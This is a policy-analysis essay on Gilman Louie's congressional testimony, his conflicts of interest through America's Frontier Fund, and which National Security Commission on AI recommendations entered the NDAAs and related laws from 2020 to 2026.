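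Louie exaggerated when he said that American military and intelligence systems were "totally dependent" on the newest chips. The commission had found in its interim report that the Pentagon's trusted supply of chips was several generations behind the commercial market, so much of the military's equipment must have been running on older chips. His claim fits the AI systems he wanted the Pentagon to buy better than the equipment it already had.

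### What the state should ask of industry

Louie thought the Pentagon bought software as if it were buying ships, in large upgrades with long gaps between them. He told Langevin that software is "a continual process". Rivals were not buying it in blocks, so the Pentagon would fall behind unless it could pay for constant improvement. Congress had begun to help by testing a single budget category for software, so that managers don't have to divide one programme among separate funds for research, purchase and maintenance. Louie called this only a start, because the department also needed buyers who understood what they were buying.

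In his written answer to Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, Louie said the Pentagon should buy commercial products whenever it could and pay for its own only where the market had nothing suitable. It would still need a core of experts, and enough knowledge in the ranks for units to adapt software to their own missions. It should also publish an unclassified list of the military problems it wanted companies to solve. This division of work is sensible, but it depends on career fields and training that the Pentagon did not yet have. Louie acknowledged this and named the lack of career fields as the biggest obstacle.

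He spoke only briefly about autonomous weapons, saying that the United States had to obey international humanitarian law and that commanders had to be accountable for deploying them. This is the commission's position, and it is open to the same objection. At Brookings he tied the subject to values, arguing that American forces trust officers and enlisted personnel to make their own decisions, so AI should help them decide, while rivals would use it for central control.

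Mike Rogers, the senior Republican on the full committee, asked whether technology companies wanted to work with the Pentagon. Louie said that people had expected In-Q-Tel to fail for the same reason and had been wrong. He said some companies would opt out, "and that's the American way", because the United States, unlike China, does not compel them to work for the government. The comparison is not Louie's, but the Pentagon later designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a dispute that began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The designation does not force a company to work for the government, but it suggests that setting conditions can have worse consequences for a company than Louie's answer implied.

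### His business interests

Louie was a venture capitalist when he gave this advice, and Langevin introduced him to the committee as one. Several of his proposals would help the kind of company he invested in, especially the proposal to buy commercial software first. But compulsory disclosure, which he also recommended, would hurt such companies by adding paperwork and perhaps driving away some foreign investment.

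The documented criticism mostly concerns what he did next. In 2021 he co-founded and became chief executive of America's Frontier Fund (AFF), which invests in fields such as chips, AI and quantum computing. Schmidt was among its backers. In May 2022 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published *Eric Schmidt's Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending*. The group noted that the commission had recommended an investment consortium modelled on In-Q-Tel and that AFF appeared to fill that role. It said Louie would probably face conflicts of interest because he was also a co-founder of Alsop Louie Partners.

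The group also pointed to a 2019 paper that Louie and a Google vice president had written for the Defense Innovation Board on the shortage of radio spectrum for 5G mobile networks. Google's parent company stood to gain if the Pentagon shared its frequencies. Louie defended sharing at the March hearing, arguing that American 5G was far slower than China's and that no single company should own the spectrum.

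Louie was seeking White House interest in a fund for these technologies while he was still a commissioner, two months after he had urged the government to spend $35 billion on chips. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* describes emails showing that he discussed the fund, AFF, in July 2021 with an adviser in the White House science office who had previously worked for the commission. They met again on 4 August. AFF was incorporated on 1 September, and the commission closed in October. The emails do not show that he was already planning the fund when he spoke in March or May.

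An AFF spokesperson, answering questions sent to Louie and his co-founder, said the two had consulted a number of experts before founding the fund. The spokesperson also said AFF had neither sought nor received money under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law subsidising the chip industry, and "did not lobby for its passage". The Tech Transparency Project found that AFF had paid a law firm at least $140,000 in lobbying fees that year, though the sum alone does not show which bill the lobbying was about. New Mexico's state investment council agreed to put $100 million into an AFF fund after Louie and a colleague pitched it in November 2022.

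AFF's leaders offered a more general defence in CyberScoop's *White House backed fund promises to accelerate ‘deep tech’ advancements in cybersecurity*. The investment fund makes profits but sits inside a non-profit, which they said would keep it to its mission, and Schmidt and other donors had given to the non-profit, not the fund. This may answer some of the concern about donors, but it does not address Louie's stake in another venture firm or his position as a government adviser. When he testified to a Senate subcommittee on supply chains in May 2022, Louie (2022) did disclose his jobs at AFF and on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, listing them beneath his name in *Prepared Statement*.

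The harshest criticism followed a remark by someone other than Louie. The Intercept's *White House-Linked Venture Capital Fund Boasts China War Would Be Great* (2023) reported that a man representing AFF at a finance event had said that, if China and Taiwan went to war, "some of our investments will 10x, like overnight". He was talking about companies that make scarce but essential components. Louie was advising both the President and the State Department at the time. AFF did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The remark is not evidence that Louie wanted a war or shaped his advice to profit from one. But a fund that invests in alternatives to vulnerable suppliers will usually gain when those suppliers fail, so the conflict of interest was inherent in the strategy he had recommended.

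## What became law and what did not, 2020 to 2026

Congress turned some of the commission's ideas into law two months before the commissioners released their final report. It drew on memos they had sent during 2020 for the FY2021 NDAA, which took effect on 1 January 2021. The FY2022 NDAA was the first for which Congress could use the final report, and President Biden signed it on 27 December 2021, after the commission had closed.

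### Drafting the bills themselves

Schmidt explained the method at a June 2023 event, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies published the transcript as *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023). A friend who had written a doctorate on commissions told him that most fail because people admire the report and then nothing happens. He and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, therefore aimed at the NDAA, which Congress passes every year. They had their staff write the legislation, an approach Schmidt called "pretty arrogant on our part".

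In NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, dated March 2020, the commissioners said that waiting another year to share their ideas would not serve the national interest, since Congress was about to settle the FY2021 budget. They attached a funding table and draft legal text. They approved 35 more recommendations on 20 July and sent them to the President and Congress two days later, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*. A third set followed later that year in NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, which has long chapters on protecting technology and on global cooperation, two of Louie's three subjects.

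The March memo shows that a separate line of effort on threats, Louie's other subject, already existed by then. The commissioners put all its recommendations in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell which of them Congress adopted.

None of the 15 commissioners was a sitting member of Congress, so the commission needed allies there, and it had unusually good ones. Stefanik had introduced the House bill to create the commission in March 2018, and Defense News' *To stay ahead of Chinese AI, senators want new commission* (2018) reported that Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced a matching bill that May. Stefanik also addressed the commissioners at their first full session. In 2020 she and Langevin sponsored 11 amendments to the NDAA based on the March memo. These legislators had a stake in the commission's success, so their praise is weak evidence of the quality of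 its work, but their stake helps explain how quickly the proposals moved.

### How many recommendations passed in the FY2021 act?

Langevin told the House Armed Services Committee in March 2021 that the first memo had led to 13 provisions in the FY2021 act, most of them about the AI workforce. All About Circuits, an engineering news site, put the figure for the commission as a whole at 17 recommendations. When the commission announced its closure, it gave the number as "over 19", according to ExecutiveGov (2021), which is equivalent to Ernst's figure of at least 20.

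These counts are compatible. Langevin counted only what came from the first memo, while the commission and Ernst probably included the later ones. He also counted provisions of the law, and one provision can carry out several recommendations. But the commission and its sponsors all had reasons to count generously, and their totals could include recommendations that Congress had adopted in a much weaker form.

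Schmidt estimated in 2023 that "something like two-thirds" of the legislation his staff had drafted was by then in the NDAA. His estimate applies only to the draft legislation, not to the more than 100 recommendations in the final report, many of which needed money or a presidential order.

### From the March memo to the statute

*Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), goes through the act section by section. Comparing it with the March memo shows how Congress changed the proposals.

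The commissioners wanted the director of the JAIC, the Pentagon's central AI office, to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Section 232 moved the director from under the chief information officer to under the Deputy Secretary, one level lower than they had asked. This was still a real promotion, because the Deputy Secretary runs the department day to day and can settle disputes between the services. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also reported to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025 it put that office under its research chief, ending the direct reporting arrangement after less than five years.

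The commissioners wanted defence and intelligence leaders to make decisions about emerging technology together, so they proposed a steering committee with three co-chairs, the second-ranking officials of the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In Section 236, Congress allowed the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee but did not require it. The section listed only Pentagon officials as required members and ended the committee's authority on 1 October 2024. The Secretary could add other people, but the law did not guarantee the intelligence agencies an equal say.

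Congress kept other proposals closer to their original form. The commissioners had wanted to change the balance between personnel offices and the managers who need the staff. Section 1751 gave the Pentagon 180 days to review how it used its powers to hire AI and software specialists directly, and to issue new guidance that made leaders more responsible for the results. The commissioners had also asked agencies to check whether they had the right mix of expertise when they bought AI. Section 235 required the Pentagon to assess whether it had the skills and resources to ensure that the AI it acquired was ethically developed, but did not forbid it to buy a system if it lacked them.

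The National AI Research Resource was a proposal to give researchers across the country access to computing power and data that only large companies could afford. The commissioners asked for a task force and a pilot programme, but Congress created only the task force, in section 5106, to study the resource's feasibility and draw up a plan. The commission shares credit for this legislation with Stanford HAI, which said it had played a leading role in shaping it. *The Great American AI Act*, a 2026 House discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, still includes a section on the resource, which suggests that its long-term legal footing remained unsettled.

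The best-known AI provision in the act has a weaker connection to the commission. Section 5102 required the White House science office to set up a National AI Initiative Office to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* (2021), the science office launched it on 12 January 2021, less than two weeks after the act became law. The commissioners' March recommendations did not include such an office, and the initiative came from a separate House bill introduced that same month. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance* (2021) noted that many of the act's AI provisions built on earlier bills from the same Congress. The commission supported the general direction, but it should not be credited with every AI section in the law.

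### The acts after the final report

Bajraktari said in Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* that, after the final report, the commissioners and staff would spend their last six months trying to get proposals into the next NDAA. In the House, Langevin and Stefanik again proposed amendments. Langevin's announcement, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security Clear Key Committee*, said the committee had adopted 11 of them by voice vote and that all 11 carried out the commission's recommendations.

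Several sections of the final FY2022 act closely match the commission's proposals. The descriptions below are based on Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*.

| Section, FY2022 act | Requirement | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | Objectives for using AI across the Pentagon, with measures of progress | Work's performance goals for AI readiness |
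| 227 | Simpler contracts for commercial AI companies, through a JAIC programme | Buying more commercial technology |
| 228 | Courses on emerging technology for generals, admirals and senior officials | Educating senior leaders, as Louie urged |
| 1118 | Federal job categories for software and data specialists | Technical career fields |
| 1531 | A plan for modern infrastructure to develop and test AI | A shared digital system for the department |

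Given who wrote the amendments, a match in content is good evidence that a section came from the commission, but it is not proof. Section 247 is certain because it names the commission. It required the Secretary of Defense to say whether the department would carry out each of the commission's recommendations to it, and to give either a plan or a reason for refusing. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* adds that the Secretary had to brief the defence committees at least once a year, including on how much money each activity received. This was the nearest thing to an official scorecard, but it went to the committees, and the requirement covered only fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so it ended well before the 2025 deadline.

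Section 7224 of the FY2023 act also explicitly requires the White House budget office to consider the commission's recommended practices for responsible AI when it writes guidance for federal agencies. Few of the commission's other ideas on ethics reached civilian government as directly.

Beyond that, there is less evidence of the commission's influence. A news report republished by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found at least 135 references to AI in the 4,408 pages of the FY2023 act and quoted a former Pentagon official who had noticed how often it mentioned speeding up adoption. The commission had urged this too, but by then so had almost everyone else, and counting mentions of AI cannot show where an idea came from.

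President Trump signed the FY2026 NDAA on 18 December 2025. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) found nearly three times as many AI measures in it as in the previous year's act. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) counted almost two dozen, some meant to speed up adoption and others requiring the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks for its own use of AI. The act also requires an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials, which looks like a successor to the committee the commissioners proposed in 2020, made compulsory this time. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since any large department that takes a new technology seriously is likely to set up a committee on it.

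### What happened to the largest proposals

The commission had the least success with the new institutions it proposed. Biden could have created the Technology Competitiveness Council without Congress by signing the commissioners' draft order, but he did not. In October 2023 he instead created a White House AI Council, chaired by his deputy chief of staff. It coordinated policy on AI alone, so it could not weigh chips, biotechnology and quantum computing against one another, which was much of the point of the original proposal. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order that had created the AI Council.

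The Digital Service Academy has not opened either. At the March 2021 hearing, Lynch said he would co-sponsor a bill to establish it, which Lori Trahan, another Massachusetts Democrat, was preparing. In the FY2023 act, Congress instead created a "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" inside the Defense Department. Despite its name, this is a scholarship programme in which students attend existing universities and then owe the department a period of work. The commissioners had recommended expanding scholarships for service in March 2020. The programme costs less than a new campus and started years sooner than one could have, but it serves the Defense Department, whereas the academy was meant to supply the whole civilian government.

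Like the academy, the National Reserve Digital Corps did not become law. Representatives Tony Gonzales and Robin Kelly introduced a bill for a similar corps in 2021, but Congress did not pass it. Part-time public service for technologists should have been easy to try at a requested $16 million a year. The proposal's failure suggests that cost was not the main obstacle to the commission's workforce plans.

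In February 2022, the House voted to exempt people with science and technology doctorates from the annual limits on green cards, which is close to what Louie had asked for. Negotiators dropped the measure from the final law that summer. In June 2023, Schmidt still listed reform of skilled immigration as unfinished, and he rated the country's progress on talent generally as "OK, not great". This is the most important failure by the commission's own reasoning, which put talent first. Louie's request for wider disclosure of foreign investment does not appear in Stanford HAI's summaries of the FY2021 and FY2022 acts.

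The FY2021 NDAA authorised grants for chip factories but did not fund them, because an NDAA permits spending and Congress normally provides the money in separate laws. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 then provided $39 billion to support manufacturing, well above the $15 billion in factory grants in the commission's funding table and slightly above the $35 billion that Schmidt and Louie had called for at Brookings. The same law also wrote into statute a new directorate at the National Science Foundation to bring research closer to the market. The directorate does part of the job the commissioners had in mind for their National Technology Foundation, but it is not a separate agency.

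The commission deserves only some of the credit for the chip funding. A worldwide shortage had closed car factories, the industry was lobbying hard, and politicians from both parties wanted plants in their own states. There were no such pressures for a digital university. This suggests that the commission's recommendations were most successful when a well-organised industry wanted the same thing.

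**Research.** In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group, four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to reach the commission's goal of at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence "as soon as possible". The senators left out the commission's 2026 target date and its proposal to double funding each year.

In March 2020 the commissioners wanted $2 billion for non-defence AI research in FY2021, about double the $973 million that the government had requested for FY2020. A year later their funding table began with the same $2 billion, but for FY2022, so the schedule had already slipped by a year. CSIS estimates that spending had more than tripled by FY2025, which is fast by federal standards, but it was still only about a tenth of what the commission wanted for FY2026.

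### Was the military "AI-ready" by 2025?

The target has no figure that would count as success, so any verdict depends on how one weighs its three parts: digital literacy in the ranks, access to software, and the infrastructure behind it.

Access improved most visibly, but very late. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors, beginning with Google's Gemini. On a generous reading, this met the requirement for access about three weeks before the deadline. But a general assistant for drafting and research falls far short of the shared data, testing tools and cloud services that Work had described to the House.

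The Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that AI use was confirmed in at least two American military operations, in Venezuela and Iran, so some commands could use AI in serious operations by then. We can infer little from them about ordinary units, which were the commission's concern, because the forces chosen for such missions usually get the best equipment and specialists first.

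The dates in the laws suggest the opposite. Work had wanted performance goals by the end of September 2021. Congress did not order them until that December, in section 226, and gave the Pentagon another 180 days, so they were due about nine months later than he had asked. Section 228 made courses on emerging technology compulsory for every general, admiral and senior civilian, but only after five years, in late December 2026, a year after the target. The legal authority for the first steering committee expired three months before 2025 began. In the last two weeks of 2025, the FY2026 act was still directing the Pentagon to develop basic standards and frameworks for its use of AI.

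Purchasing was another weakness. Schmidt said in 2023 that the government was "really bad at buying and doing software" and complained that small teams could not get in to fix things. He had spent years trying to change this, so he had little reason to understate any progress.

The Pentagon seems to have partly met the target. By the end of 2025 it had made AI tools available to most of its people and could use AI in real operations, claims it could make with far more confidence than in 2021. It had not finished the slower work on training, career paths and common infrastructure. The commissioners had expected that work to come first, but companies produced models that almost anyone could use by typing a question, and these tools spread through the department before the work was complete.
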